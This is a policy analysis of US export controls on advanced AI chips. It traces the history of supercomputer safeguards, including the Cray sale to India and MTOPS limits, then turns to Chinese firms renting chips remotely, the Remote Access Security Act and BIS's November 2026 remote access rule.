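CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, co-written by a former TSMC lawyer, generally credited the rule with closing a real loophole, but warned that its effects were wider than the industry had expected. A company could need a licence for a chip well below the performance limits simply because nobody BIS trusted would vouch for it. The analysis also questioned whether BIS had the capacity to enforce its new rules. Authorised designers had been due to start applying for approved status in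 April 2026, but that month BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December. The delay was partly to give BIS more time to process applications, which lends some support to the analysis's concern about capacity.

### Fewer ways out

Some members of Congress thought the rule was too loose. The Star's *US lawmakers urge tighter rules on contract chipmakers* (2026) reports that in June 2026 two senators, one from each party, urged the administration to stop foundries from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries.

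BIS tightened the presumption in the same November 2026 rule that dealt with remote access. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in a South Korean trade newspaper, explains the change. Designers can no longer rely on an attestation from the foundry or an approved packager if they or their ultimate parent are located in China, Russia or another country of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. They can use only the approved or authorised designer route. The aim is to stop Chinese-funded front companies in Southeast Asia from splitting a design into chips that each stay below the transistor limit. The article expected the change to hurt South Korean companies, six of which are approved packagers, because smaller designers without approved status had relied on the routes that BIS closed.

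Chinese designers can't become approved or authorised, so for them the presumption now amounts to a licence requirement for every modern logic chip. In 2025, CSIS advised them to switch to approved packagers outside China, but that option is no longer available. A Singaporean designer can still apply for approval, but BIS considers an applicant's compliance record and its history of buying advanced chips. An honest start-up has neither, so its application looks much like one from a front company.

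A government could apply a similar presumption to cloud computing by treating every rental of more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips as a rental to a restricted customer unless the provider had evidence of who ultimately owned the customer. The provider can count the chips as reliably as a foundry can measure a chip's area. A foundry can use the transistor count to rule out a dangerous chip, but a provider would still need evidence about the customer, because a large rental can be innocent. A presumption about purpose would be worse, because customers have no good way to prove in advance what they won't do.

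### A careless seller, a deceived seller and a change of use

A distributor that sells servers to anyone who pays, without asking what they are for, probably doesn't violate the ordinary end-use controls if an order raises no red flags. But if the buyer is a new company with a freight agent's address, BIS can argue that the distributor consciously disregarded the signs. A bank that asked its customers nothing would violate know-your-customer rules even if none of them looked suspicious.

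The remote access rule moves exporters closer to the bank standard. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires chip exporters, data centres and foreign foundries to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including their direct or indirect ownership. But the licence requirement still depends on knowledge, so it is unclear how BIS would treat a seller that checked very little but encountered no red flags.

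Suppose a seller asks careful questions, and the buyer claims to do weather forecasting, provides convincing contracts and then uses the chips for military work. The seller didn't know, so it is not liable under an end-use control, and punishing it would achieve little because it had no practical way to discover the truth. But the military user still has the chips. A foundry's customer can also lie about a chip's performance, and the foundry could then be liable for exporting a restricted chip even though it was deceived. That liability is easier to defend where the foundry can measure the chip itself, and the presumption gives it a reason to do so.

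The last case is a data centre in Malaysia that buys chips for local customers and, a year later, rents most of them to a company from Shanghai. Under the EAR, a change of use or user within a country counts as a new transfer, which may need its own licence. Morrison Foerster explain that under the remote access rule, the original seller's knowledge is assessed at the time of its own transaction, but the rule also covers later changes of use, even if the chips' new holder had no part in the original sale. The data centre's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must then apply for any licence required.

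The original seller keeps some responsibility. The EAR also forbid a company to service an item that it knows someone has exported or transferred illegally, so a seller that learned of an unlicensed change would have to stop repairing the servers. But the seller has no general duty to monitor them, and the data centre would have little reason to report the change.

### Before and after delivery

An exporter makes its main judgement before delivery, with the information it has then. If that judgement is wrong, the exporter can refuse the next order, but it can't switch off the server it has already sold. A bank can start with less information because it keeps seeing the customer's payments and can close the account.

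A cloud provider resembles both an exporter and a bank. Before giving Newco access to 500 chips, it has to decide whether to accept Newco as a customer, much as an exporter decides whether to ship. It then has a continuing relationship with Newco for 60 days, as a bank does with its customers. Suppose that on day 20 a Newco engineer contacts technical support from an email address at the Chinese company on the Entity List. The provider now has important information that it lacked when it signed the contract. If only the provider's knowledge at signing mattered legally, it could ignore the email and collect rent for another 40 days. If each day's service counted as a new transaction, it would have to look into the email before letting Newco continue.

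## How supercomputer exports were controlled and monitored

From the 1980s, the United States let companies sell supercomputers, the fastest machines of their day, to some countries only if the buyer accepted limits on who could use them and for what. It tried to supervise the machines for years after delivery. A supercomputer could forecast the weather, but it could also help to design nuclear weapons and missiles or break codes. A cloud provider faces a similar problem when a customer says it does weather forecasting.

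### The agreement with Japan

By the early 1980s Japanese companies were building machines that could compete with the best American ones, so American controls alone would not keep supercomputers from anyone. In 1984 the American and Japanese governments agreed to coordinate their exports. For the first seven years the agreement covered a list of the ten or so fastest models, according to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study sponsored by the Commerce and Defense Departments. The American government published no rules, and Commerce officials settled the conditions of each sale informally with the few manufacturers. The manufacturers came to suspect that the decisions were arbitrary and that Japanese companies were treated more leniently.

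In 1991 the United States and Japan replaced the list with a performance limit and gave each other 30 days to review licence applications. The conditions for exporting computers above the limit depended on the buyer's country. Sales between the United States and Japan needed no safeguards, and sales to close allies such as Britain needed minimal ones. Buyers in countries such as South Korea and Sweden needed a safeguards plan. In riskier countries the buyer's government also had to certify the plan. Every safeguard applied to sales to countries such as Iran, but the two governments would generally refuse the licence anyway.

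### What the buyer signed

Early safeguards included round-the-clock surveillance, software that recorded what the computer did, and limits on who could get near it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* contains a standard plan from the 2000s that gave most of the duties to the buyer. The buyer promised not to use the machine for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for missiles to deliver them. It had to guard the machine, decide which users were acceptable, and run software that logged their activity. Its security staff had to check the logs and remove any program that broke the licence conditions. The buyer also had to keep the logs for at least two years and get permission before upgrading or moving the machine.

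The exporter obtained the signed plan and passed it to the government. The buyer also had to report security breaches to the exporter. In some cases the buyer's own government had to certify the plan, for instance if the buyer was a military organisation or a university in a country of concern. The Commerce Department decided whether to grant the licence. American officials or the exporter's staff could inspect the machine, sometimes at short notice.

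The Bureau of Industry and Security told exporters, in its *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses* (online in 2004), to state in every application whether anyone would use the machine remotely, from where, and with how much freedom. If remote users could run any program they liked, somebody at each remote site might have to sign an addition to the plan. If they could only run, say, their company's accounting software, one signature from the parent company or the system administrator was enough. The standard plan made the same distinction by defining "computational access" as the ability to create, load or execute a program, which excluded a bank clerk entering transactions. A customer renting infrastructure as a service (IaaS) would clearly have had computational access.

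The conditions were strict on paper, but Commerce did little to monitor them. When GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) examined how the government monitored licence conditions, Commerce officials said that they might have reviewed computer logs in the past but no longer did. They had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They considered monitoring ultimately the exporter's responsibility. But an exporter had little incentive to police a customer it hoped to sell to again, and the plan mostly relied on the customer to police its own staff.

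### A Cray for India's monsoon

India wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. The kind it wanted could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful computers took more than 150. India had tested a nuclear device in 1974 and bought most of its weapons from the Soviet Union, so many officials in Washington disliked the idea.

The talks were deadlocked for a year, partly over safeguards. The United States had wanted Americans to operate the computer and make surprise inspections, and India objected that this would infringe its sovereignty. In December 1986, The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* described a tentative agreement. The details were secret, but the United States had reportedly dropped both demands. India had also shown interest in a Japanese model, and the United States and Japan had just agreed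 on ground rules for competing for the sale.

The other dispute was over the model. India had asked for a two-processor XMP-24 from the American company Cray Research. In October 1987 it settled for the single-processor XMP-14, in a deal worth $20 million according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. Only Western allies and an oil company in Saudi Arabia had bought that model before. In November 1987 an Indian minister told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, that the smaller machine met India's needs and used the same type of processor as the XMP-24. So the compromise gave India the same technology but less computing power.

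The weather centre, NCMRWF, inaugurated the Cray in March 1989. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996), an Indian magazine article, reports that the machine remained under direct American security until 1994. The safeguards seem to have worked at least once. In 1992 the Times of India complained of "American highhandedness" because Indian scientists had tried and failed to get access to the Cray for urgent calculations on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. The journalist Stuart Auerbach described the episode in a March 1993 article, which the web page *Delayed delivery obsoleted sn1205 before delivery* (2021) reprints. Cray's staff cited the episode as proof that safeguards could stop misuse.

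The safeguards that satisfied American officials for the weather centre's computer didn't satisfy them for the next sale, a $10 million machine that Cray had built for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. This may be because the institute did a wider range of work than the weather centre. Officials spent two years arguing about how to keep the machine away from weapons work, and India gave up in December 1992. By then nobody else wanted a computer based on 11-year-old technology, so it stayed in Cray's factory in Wisconsin, where engineers used its insides to test spare parts.

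Meanwhile, India had spent another $10 million on developing its own supercomputer, the Param, by linking as many as 256 small, readily available computers. Auerbach reported that the latest Param was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had failed to get. It cost $350,000, and its 14 buyers included two research institutes in Russia.

That comparison makes the Param look better than it was. A linked machine reaches its top speed only on problems that divide easily into parts, and programmers have to rewrite their software for it. An engineer who had helped to move the weather centre's forecasting program to the Param told Martin and Raghuram that the results were inexact and the performance unstable. He had since gone to work for Cray's new owner, and the Param's director disagreed with him. But the head of computing at India's main nuclear research centre, which had its own linked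 machine, said in 1996 that the centre planned to buy a Cray for high-speed jobs.

### A limit that had to keep moving

From 1991 the limit used a measure called millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials calculated it from a computer's design, with a correction for the length of the numbers it handled, much as total processing performance (TPP) does for AI chips today. These were the main steps:

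| Date | Limit | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 100 million floating-point operations per second | New models added to the US–Japan list |
| 1991 | 195 MTOPS | Machines that needed safeguards |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | Machines that needed safeguards |
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones | Licences for China, India, Russia and others in "tier 3" |
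| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | Licences for all buyers in tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | Licences for tier 3 |

The last step, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), more than doubled the previous limit of 85,000 MTOPS. Between 1991 and 2002 the limit rose almost a thousandfold, doubling about every 13 months, but it still lagged behind the market for much of that time. During a visit by President Clinton in early 1993, an employee of Silicon Graphics, a maker of graphics workstations, asked him to raise the limit because the company's desktop products exceeded it. By 1998 an ordinary personal computer with a Pentium II processor was rated at 408 MTOPS, twice the supercomputer threshold of 1991.

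Goodman and colleagues tried to find a stronger basis for the limit. They assumed that important military work needs very fast computers, that hostile countries have the skill to do such work, and that governments can control the computers. They then looked for two numbers.

1. The lower bound is the performance of machines that governments can't realistically control, because they are small, cheap, easy to upgrade or sold in large numbers through many dealers.
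2. The upper bound is the performance needed by the least demanding important military applications above that level.

A limit below the lower bound burdens sellers without any benefit, and one above the upper bound allows exports of the machines that matter. Mid-1995 estimates put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They also identified a cluster of military research applications starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and another group, used in military operations, starting at about 10,000. That left room for a sensible limit, but the lower bound was expected to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000, by which time it would have overtaken both groups.

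The study's method is better than its numbers. GAO criticised it for offering no real evidence that machines below 7,000 MTOPS would be uncontrollable. For example, the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult could be anything from 200 to several thousand. The study also covered only American military uses, because the US government had not systematically collected information on what other countries did with their computers. GAO found that few foreign companies sold comparable machines, and that their governments restricted exports too. GAO and the study could both be right, because GAO was asking whether a buyer in China could get such a computer from a foreign manufacturer, while Goodman and colleagues were also worried about American machines leaking through dealers and the second-hand market.

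The government used the study to justify the 1996 limits, but it kept the limit for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS, well below the level the study described as controllable. Officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen that limit.

### Clusters of ordinary machines

A cluster is a group of ordinary computers that work on parts of the same problem and exchange results over a network. Export officials rated each machine separately. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processors were rated between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. A buyer in China could therefore import 20 single-processor machines, each far below the 28,000 MTOPS limit, whose ratings added up to roughly 70,000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had already built clusters of about that power from readily available parts, and called the control system ineffective. An Indian facility on the Entity List was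 advertising its own cluster design.

The MTOPS measure made things worse because it depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and neglected how quickly data moved between processors and memory, or between machines. Two computers with the same rating could therefore perform very differently in practice. Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, did however point out that clusters were harder to run than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. That slowed buyers with few specialists, but it probably would not have slowed a national weapons programme for long.

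BIS required exporters to add up linked systems on a licence application. If a customer had a machine of 69,000 MTOPS and wanted to add 140,000 MTOPS, the exporter had to apply for a licence for 209,000 MTOPS. This worked only if an exporter applied for a licence, and selling a buyer many small computers never required one.

GAO collected 12 ideas for fixing the system, such as counting processors or tying the limit to a public list of the world's 500 fastest computers. Most did not address clusters. One was to attach a device that monitored the exported computer and reported back to the United States. Experts objected that the customer could tamper with the device, that honest buyers would resent it, and that it couldn't show what the calculations were for.

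### Time, visibility and lost sales

Defenders can say the controls bought time. Goodman and colleagues found few Cold War cases of a hostile country secretly acquiring and using a Western supercomputer. That count would miss any acquisitions that stayed secret, but GAO reported in 1998 that various observers put Russia three to ten years behind the West in developing computers, though Russia's economic troubles caused some of that lag. Gary Milhollin, who ran a think tank opposed to the spread of nuclear weapons, thought India's need to build its own machine vindicated the policy. He argued that a country that can make a pistol still shouldn't be sold an assault rifle.

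The delay mattered more for some weapons than for others. According to an Energy Department study that GAO cites, a new nuclear state could design simple bombs on personal computers. Faster machines would help China most, especially if a test ban forced it to rely on simulation. India carried out nuclear tests in May 1998 despite years of restrictions.

Licensing also gave the government a record of who had which machine. In fiscal year 1995 Commerce approved 395 supercomputer licences and refused one, so it attached conditions far more often than it blocked sales. Two years later, after the limits had risen, it approved only 42, although exports of machines above the old or new limits had grown from 301 to 3,330. Exporters now had to judge whether a buyer was civilian or military. They also had to report sales made without a licence, but some listed a dealer as the final user and "resale"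 as the use.

The Israeli government wanted a Cray supercomputer for a site closed to American personnel, but the officials who reviewed nuclear exports voted against it. Once the limit rose to 7,000 MTOPS, the machine no longer needed a security plan and the sale could go ahead, as the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* recounts. In January 1997, the head of Russia's nuclear ministry announced at a press conference that the ministry had acquired five American supercomputers, according to Diamond (1997), in *U.S. Investigating Computer Exports To Russian Nuclear Weapons Labs*. An IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

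Congress responded by requiring exporters to notify Commerce of every planned sale above 2,000 MTOPS to tier 3 countries, and the government then had ten days to object. Commerce also had to visit each such machine after delivery. The visits could show that a computer was still in place, but laboratory experts told GAO that hiding its use was easy. The visiting officials also had no computer training. China had not allowed any visits before June 1998, when it reportedly agreed to them.

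Sellers thought the controls mostly hurt them. A Cray manager told Auerbach that the government had "essentially created competition" for American companies by driving India to build the Param. That seems overstated, since American companies still dominated the foreign market in 1998 and Indian laboratories still wanted Crays. But the Bangalore sale shows that a slow decision can hurt a company more than a refusal. If the government had refused promptly, Cray could have sold the machine elsewhere while it was still modern.

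The controls probably gained useful time while only a few companies made supercomputers and each purchase was large and conspicuous. By the late 1990s the benefit was much smaller. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, judged the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". They had trouble finding military applications that were extremely important, likely to be pursued by a hostile country, and dependent on computers whose export governments could still control.

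### When the provider keeps the machine

The Indian weather centre's Cray was in New Delhi, so the United States needed India's consent for every guard and inspection. A cloud provider keeps the chips, so it can monitor or cut off a customer without the consent of the customer's government. It is also independent of the customer, whereas most supercomputer buyers had to inspect their own programs and read their own logs. Sovereignty is still a problem when the data centre is abroad. American officials can ask a provider in Malaysia for its records, but they need Malaysia's consent to inspect the site.

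The old rule on remote users could cover the data centre in Kuala Lumpur almost unchanged. The licence application would have to mention Newco, and because Newco can run its own programs, someone there might have to sign an undertaking about their use. A determined customer could still sign falsely, but it would then be much harder to claim that nobody had asked. In August 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748* still required a signed plan with licence applications for high-performance computers going to tier 3 countries.

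The weather centre was manageable because its computer had one main purpose and a known group of users, so an engineer with missile calculations stood out. Those conditions are harder to copy at a cloud provider, where customers expect to run whatever they like and an unusual calculation is much harder to spot. A licence could limit a risky customer to approved programs, as the old plans sometimes did, but few AI developers would rent chips on those terms.

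Clusters are less of a loophole now because the current limits apply to individual chips, so a buyer can't avoid them by importing controlled chips one at a time. A cloud provider can also add up everything a customer rents from it. But it can't see what the customer rents elsewhere, and ordinary chips will keep improving, so any limit will still need the yearly review that Goodman and colleagues recommended in 1995. They noted that the government tended to delay reviews until industry complained loudly enough.

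A cloud rule would also need officials to read what providers send them. The Commerce Department stopped examining the logs of the supercomputers it licensed, even though it had the right to and was approving at most a few hundred machines a year.

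## Whether renting out a chip counts as exporting it

The old supercomputer licences could cover remote users because they were licences to ship a computer abroad. The Commerce Department could refuse the shipment, so it could also insist on knowing who would log in. When a Chinese company rents chips already in a data centre in Virginia or Malaysia, nobody ships anything, and until November 2026 American export law usually required no licence for the rental.

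### Exports, re-exports and remote access

Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), sending an item out of the United States is an export, and sending it from one foreign country to another is a re-export. Changing its user or its use within one foreign country is an in-country transfer. An item can be a physical product, software or technology, which in export law means technical information such as blueprints. With remote access, someone uses an item over a network from somewhere else, so the item doesn't move and the remote user never possesses it.

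In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion (a written answer to a question about how its rules apply) on grid and cloud computing. It concluded that providing computing capacity is a service outside the EAR, because the customer gets the results of its calculations but no hardware, software or technology from the provider. However, a provider that sent the customer controlled software to install was exporting that software, and Americans still could not knowingly help anyone build weapons of mass destruction.

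A second opinion, in January 2011, addressed whether providers needed licences for foreign system administrators, since export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. BIS said they did not, because the exporter of data in the cloud is the customer who put it there. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS reaffirmed its view of cloud computing in 2014. BIS also held that no export took place when foreigners used a program on an American server, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

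It was reasonable to read the rules as not treating rental as export, because they were written for things that move. That reading fit less well after October 2022, when BIS began to control AI chips because of the computing they do. Keeping a chip at home prevents a rival from copying it or taking it apart, but a rival who rents it remotely can still use it for much the same computing.

### Shenzhen University's Amazon account

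Shenzhen University's use of Amazon's cloud is the best-known example of the gap. Reuters reported in August 2024 that the university had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) through an intermediary on an Amazon account that gave it access to A100 and H100 chips. An American company would have needed a licence to sell the university either chip. Amazon replied that it complied with American law, which was correct under BIS's reading of the EAR.

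At Amazon's March 2025 rate, the $28,000 would pay for only about 7,100 hours on a single H100, or roughly 1/800 of the computing used to train GPT-4. So the case proves that the law had a gap, but it is weak evidence of how much China gained from it.

Later estimates are much larger. A study by the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, found that China gets most of its remote access to American AI chips in third countries and about 13 percent from data centres in the United States (described in Rogelberg, 2026, *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*). ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, accounts for most of the American share. The study's central estimate is that by the end of 2026 ByteDance will be renting the equivalent of 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips from American providers, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000. Each of these chips is more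 than twice as fast as an H100, so 60,000 of them running at full speed could repeat GPT-4's training in about two days. However, some of the chips may not be used for AI development.

### Supervised access or none

Egan and Heim opposed a ban on remote access because a cloud provider, unlike a seller of chips, can measure how much computing a Chinese customer uses and cut off access. The United States could therefore limit these rentals and lower the limit later, whereas a ban would send the customers to suppliers that American officials can't supervise.

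Chinese companies' behaviour lends this some support. Rogelberg cites a May 2026 analysis by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, which suggests that these companies prefer data centres in third countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily in the United States.

Advocates of closing remote access argue that the rules should treat it the same way as physical access. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an advocacy group's endorsement of the bill, objects that foreign adversaries can use the cloud to reach chips they may not acquire physically. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and having them, but he drew the opposite conclusion, calling remote access "a feature" of the earlier policy.

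Supervised access depends on how well the provider checks customers at the start, because the provider can switch off the chips but can't take back a model that a customer has finished training. The customer downloads the weights, normally without needing a licence. (Morrison Foerster note that BIS created a special export category for model weights in January 2025, never enforced it, and has now deleted it.) If training takes two months and the provider discovers the customer's Chinese parent in the third, cutting the customer off achieves very little.

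A ban needs those checks too, because a provider can't refuse Chinese customers it hasn't identified. A company like Newco, with its Singaporean certificate and Singaporean director, would pass a careless check under either policy. So the two sides disagree mainly about what should happen once a provider has identified a Chinese customer.

The case for a ban on renting out chips depends partly on where the customer would go instead. Chinese AI chips are still considerably weaker than American ones, according to Rogelberg. This strengthens the case for a ban, provided it also covers foreign data centres that use Nvidia chips. A ban that covered only American providers would mostly move the business to places like Malaysia, as Egan and Heim feared.

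The case for supervised access over a ban also depends on whether the government monitors how much computing customers rent. ByteDance's suppliers know exactly how many chip-hours it rents, while outside researchers can't estimate the figure to within a factor of ten. No American rule requires the suppliers to report it routinely to the government, because Commerce never finished its 2024 proposal. Egan and Heim defended access with reporting, but the United States has so far allowed access without it. For data centres on American soil, supervised access would probably still work better than a ban if Congress or Commerce required the supervision. The argument is much weaker for data centres in other countries, because American officials can't easily check a foreign operator's usage records.

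### Guidance, a sales policy and two bills

BIS first dealt with remote AI training by explaining how existing rules applied to it. In guidance issued in May 2025, it warned that exporters may need a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider if they know the provider will train AI models for companies from China or another arms-embargoed country, and that the models will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning also covered chips the provider already had and Americans who supported such training. But exporters seldom know that a model will serve military intelligence, so the guidance mostly did not affect a Chinese company training a commercial chatbot in Malaysia.

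In January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy on selling chips to China itself. It had presumed it would refuse licences, but now considers them case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed. These include Nvidia's H200, which is about as fast as the H100 but has more memory. The conditions cap total shipments and require the buyer to screen its remote users. The applicant must also tell BIS which remote users are in China, Russia or six other places, or have an ultimate parent headquartered there (Federal Register, 2026).

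An independent laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves the United States to confirm that the chips match the application. No such check applies to the list of users, which would have to come from the Chinese buyer. The buyer would have to turn away customers in its own country, possibly including the armed forces, on behalf of the American government, and it would have little independence from the customers it was supposed to screen.

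The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access even when nothing is shipped. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the legal basis for the EAR. According to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026), foreign entities would need a licence from BIS to use controlled items through a cloud network or similar system. That requirement could apply whether the data centre is in Virginia or Malaysia.

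The House took up the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). It passed the bill by 369 votes to 22, according to the bill-tracking site The Lobby (*Remote Access Security Act*). The Senate referred the bill to the Banking Committee, and PolicySoup, another bill-tracking site, lists it at the committee stage (*H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*). In December the House added three other chip-export bills, the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts, to its annual defence bill. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, doesn't list the Remote Access Security Act among them.

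A milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, followed in June 2026. It would let cloud providers voluntarily tell Commerce about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, by the news agency IANS (2026). The bill's Democratic sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, complained of China "simply renting what they can't buy". Voluntary reporting seems a weak answer to that complaint. Banks have to report their suspicions, but a cloud provider would have a choice, and little commercial reason to report a customer it might then lose.

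### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS issued the remote access rule before the Senate acted. It is an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency takes public comments. Comments are due by 19 January 2027. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that BIS cited the 2018 act as its authority for skipping the usual notice-and-comment process. Commerce's 2024 proposal for cloud providers had gone through that process and stalled.

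The rule uses "super intelligence", or SI, throughout in place of the "artificial intelligence" of earlier rules. BIS explains in a footnote that an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, prompted the change. The new term doesn't mean that a chip or model must be more capable than before for the rule to cover it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's staff for foreign and defence policy. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. BIS still has to interpret the rule and decide which licences to grant.

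The rule places an end-use control on chips rather than defining their rental as an export. A supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that gives a "significant" volume of computing power to companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's, in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. The limit is 12,000,000 TPP in total, or about 750 H100s. Wiley's lawyers conclude that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud services without fully reversing it. BIS says it will consider applications case by case, so the rule is not formally a ban.

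The control also covers chips inside foreign-made equipment. The EAR exempt many foreign products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts, but Morrison Foerster point out that suppliers can't use that exemption for this equipment.

**Knowledge** has the same broad meaning here as elsewhere in the EAR. A supplier has knowledge if it has read a Malaysian operator's business plan that lists customers in Shanghai. If the operator has no customers yet and plausibly expects local ones, the supplier probably doesn't have knowledge.

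A company's **ultimate parent** is the company at the top of its chain of ownership, however many holding companies lie in between. The test works well for an ordinary subsidiary but is less clear for Newco, in which a Chinese company openly owns 40 percent and may control the rest through its employees. A company can also move its headquarters, as Manus, an AI start-up founded in China, did when it moved to Singapore in 2025. If a company really leaves China and has no Chinese parent, the rule doesn't seem to cover its rentals, even if most of its investors are Chinese. If it moves only on paper, BIS can argue that its headquarters is still in China, but someone first has to find out where the managers work.

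An operator must add up the computing power it supplies from linked data centres, which are sites that work as a unified whole, sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data between them. If three linked sites each provide 300 H100s to the same Chinese company, each site supplies 4,800,000 TPP, which is below the limit, but together they supply 14,400,000 TPP, which is above it.

**Later changes of use.** If a data centre starts serving such customers on this scale after receiving its chips, its owner, its operator or any "other party making the transfer" must get a licence. The change of use counts as an in-country transfer even though the chips don't move.

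**The 90-day deadline.** BIS wrote a separate provision for data centres that were already serving these customers before 19 November, because they have not changed anything. They must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Applying by then is not enough, and the government may take up to 90 days to resolve an application. The threat is unusual because it concerns the operator's next purchase of chips, so it will worry a growing company much more than one that already has all the chips it wants.

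No licence is needed for commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. BIS reasons that these don't pose the same threat to national security. The exception clearly benefits ByteDance, but the company also develops general-purpose AI models and can use the same chips for both. The exception therefore depends on the customer's purpose, which is the hardest thing for a provider to check.

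Chip exporters, data centres and foreign foundries must check ownership more thoroughly than the law requires of banks. Newco's bank could stop once it had the director's name, but a data centre that found that a Chinese company owned 40 percent of Newco would have to keep asking. An operator that only copied a bank's ownership form could miss the fact the rule depends on.

### A subsidiary in Singapore

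Suppose a Shanghai technology company wholly owns a subsidiary in Singapore with a real office and 50 engineers. The subsidiary can't buy advanced chips without a licence, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms. Whether it can rent them depends on the date, the place and the purpose.

| What the subsidiary does | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
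|---|---|---|
| Buys 2,000 H100s for its own use in Singapore | Licence | Licence |
| Rents 2,000 H100s in Malaysia to train a language model | No licence, unless somebody knew of a weapons or military-intelligence use | Licence, for the chip supplier or the data centre |
| Rents 2,000 H100s in Malaysia to recommend products in an online shop | No licence | No licence for the rental |
| Rents 2,000 H100s in Virginia to train a language model | No licence, with the same exception | No change |

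The last row follows from the definitions. BIS writes that the control applies to data centres "wherever located", but the licence is for an export, a re-export or an in-country transfer, which means a transfer within a foreign country. An American company that installs a chip in Virginia does none of these. An American provider could therefore move the subsidiary's work from Malaysia to Virginia and continue it without a licence.

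Egan and Heim might consider such a move an improvement, because the chips would be under American jurisdiction and a court could order the provider to hand over its records. But the provider would have no general duty to identify the subsidiary's parent or report what the subsidiary rents. The rule puts the heaviest checks on the data centres that American officials have most trouble inspecting and leaves out the ones they could inspect most easily. Before the rule, only about 13 percent of China's remote access came from American data centres, but that share could well rise now.

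Shenzhen University's account would also still need no licence. It was far too small, even if the chips had been outside the United States.

### A reseller in Kuala Lumpur

Now suppose the subsidiary goes to the reseller in Kuala Lumpur, which rents the 2,000 chips from an American provider's data centre elsewhere in Malaysia. The provider's contract is with a Malaysian company, but the rule covers both direct and indirect access. If the provider knows who the final customer is, it must still get a licence before the work begins.

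If the provider doesn't know, the result depends on why. A provider that told its sales staff never to ask resellers about their customers would be wilfully blind. One that asked, received a false name with convincing papers and saw no red flags probably has no knowledge in the legal sense. The reseller that lied could be the "other party making the transfer", although it has never owned or handled a chip. BIS could still put the reseller on the Entity List. That would hurt a reseller with a business to protect, but a front company could close and reopen under another name.

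The provider's best protection is a contract that requires the reseller to name its large customers and their ultimate parent companies, and lets the provider cut off access to the chips if an answer is false. Since resellers won't want to show a competitor their client list, an independent auditor could review the names and tell the provider only whether a licence was needed.

Newco's rental of 500 H100s comes to 8,000,000 TPP, so it would stay below the limit if the data centre had no other customers of this kind.

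### Supporters and industry

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China and co-sponsored the Cloud Security Act, welcomed the rule as "an important step". His statement appears in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), but that title overstates the result, since the loophole is still open in the United States. Konstantin Pilz, a co-author of the Center for Technology and Statecraft study, told Rogelberg that American data centres give Chinese companies predictable access to the chips without the risks of smuggling.

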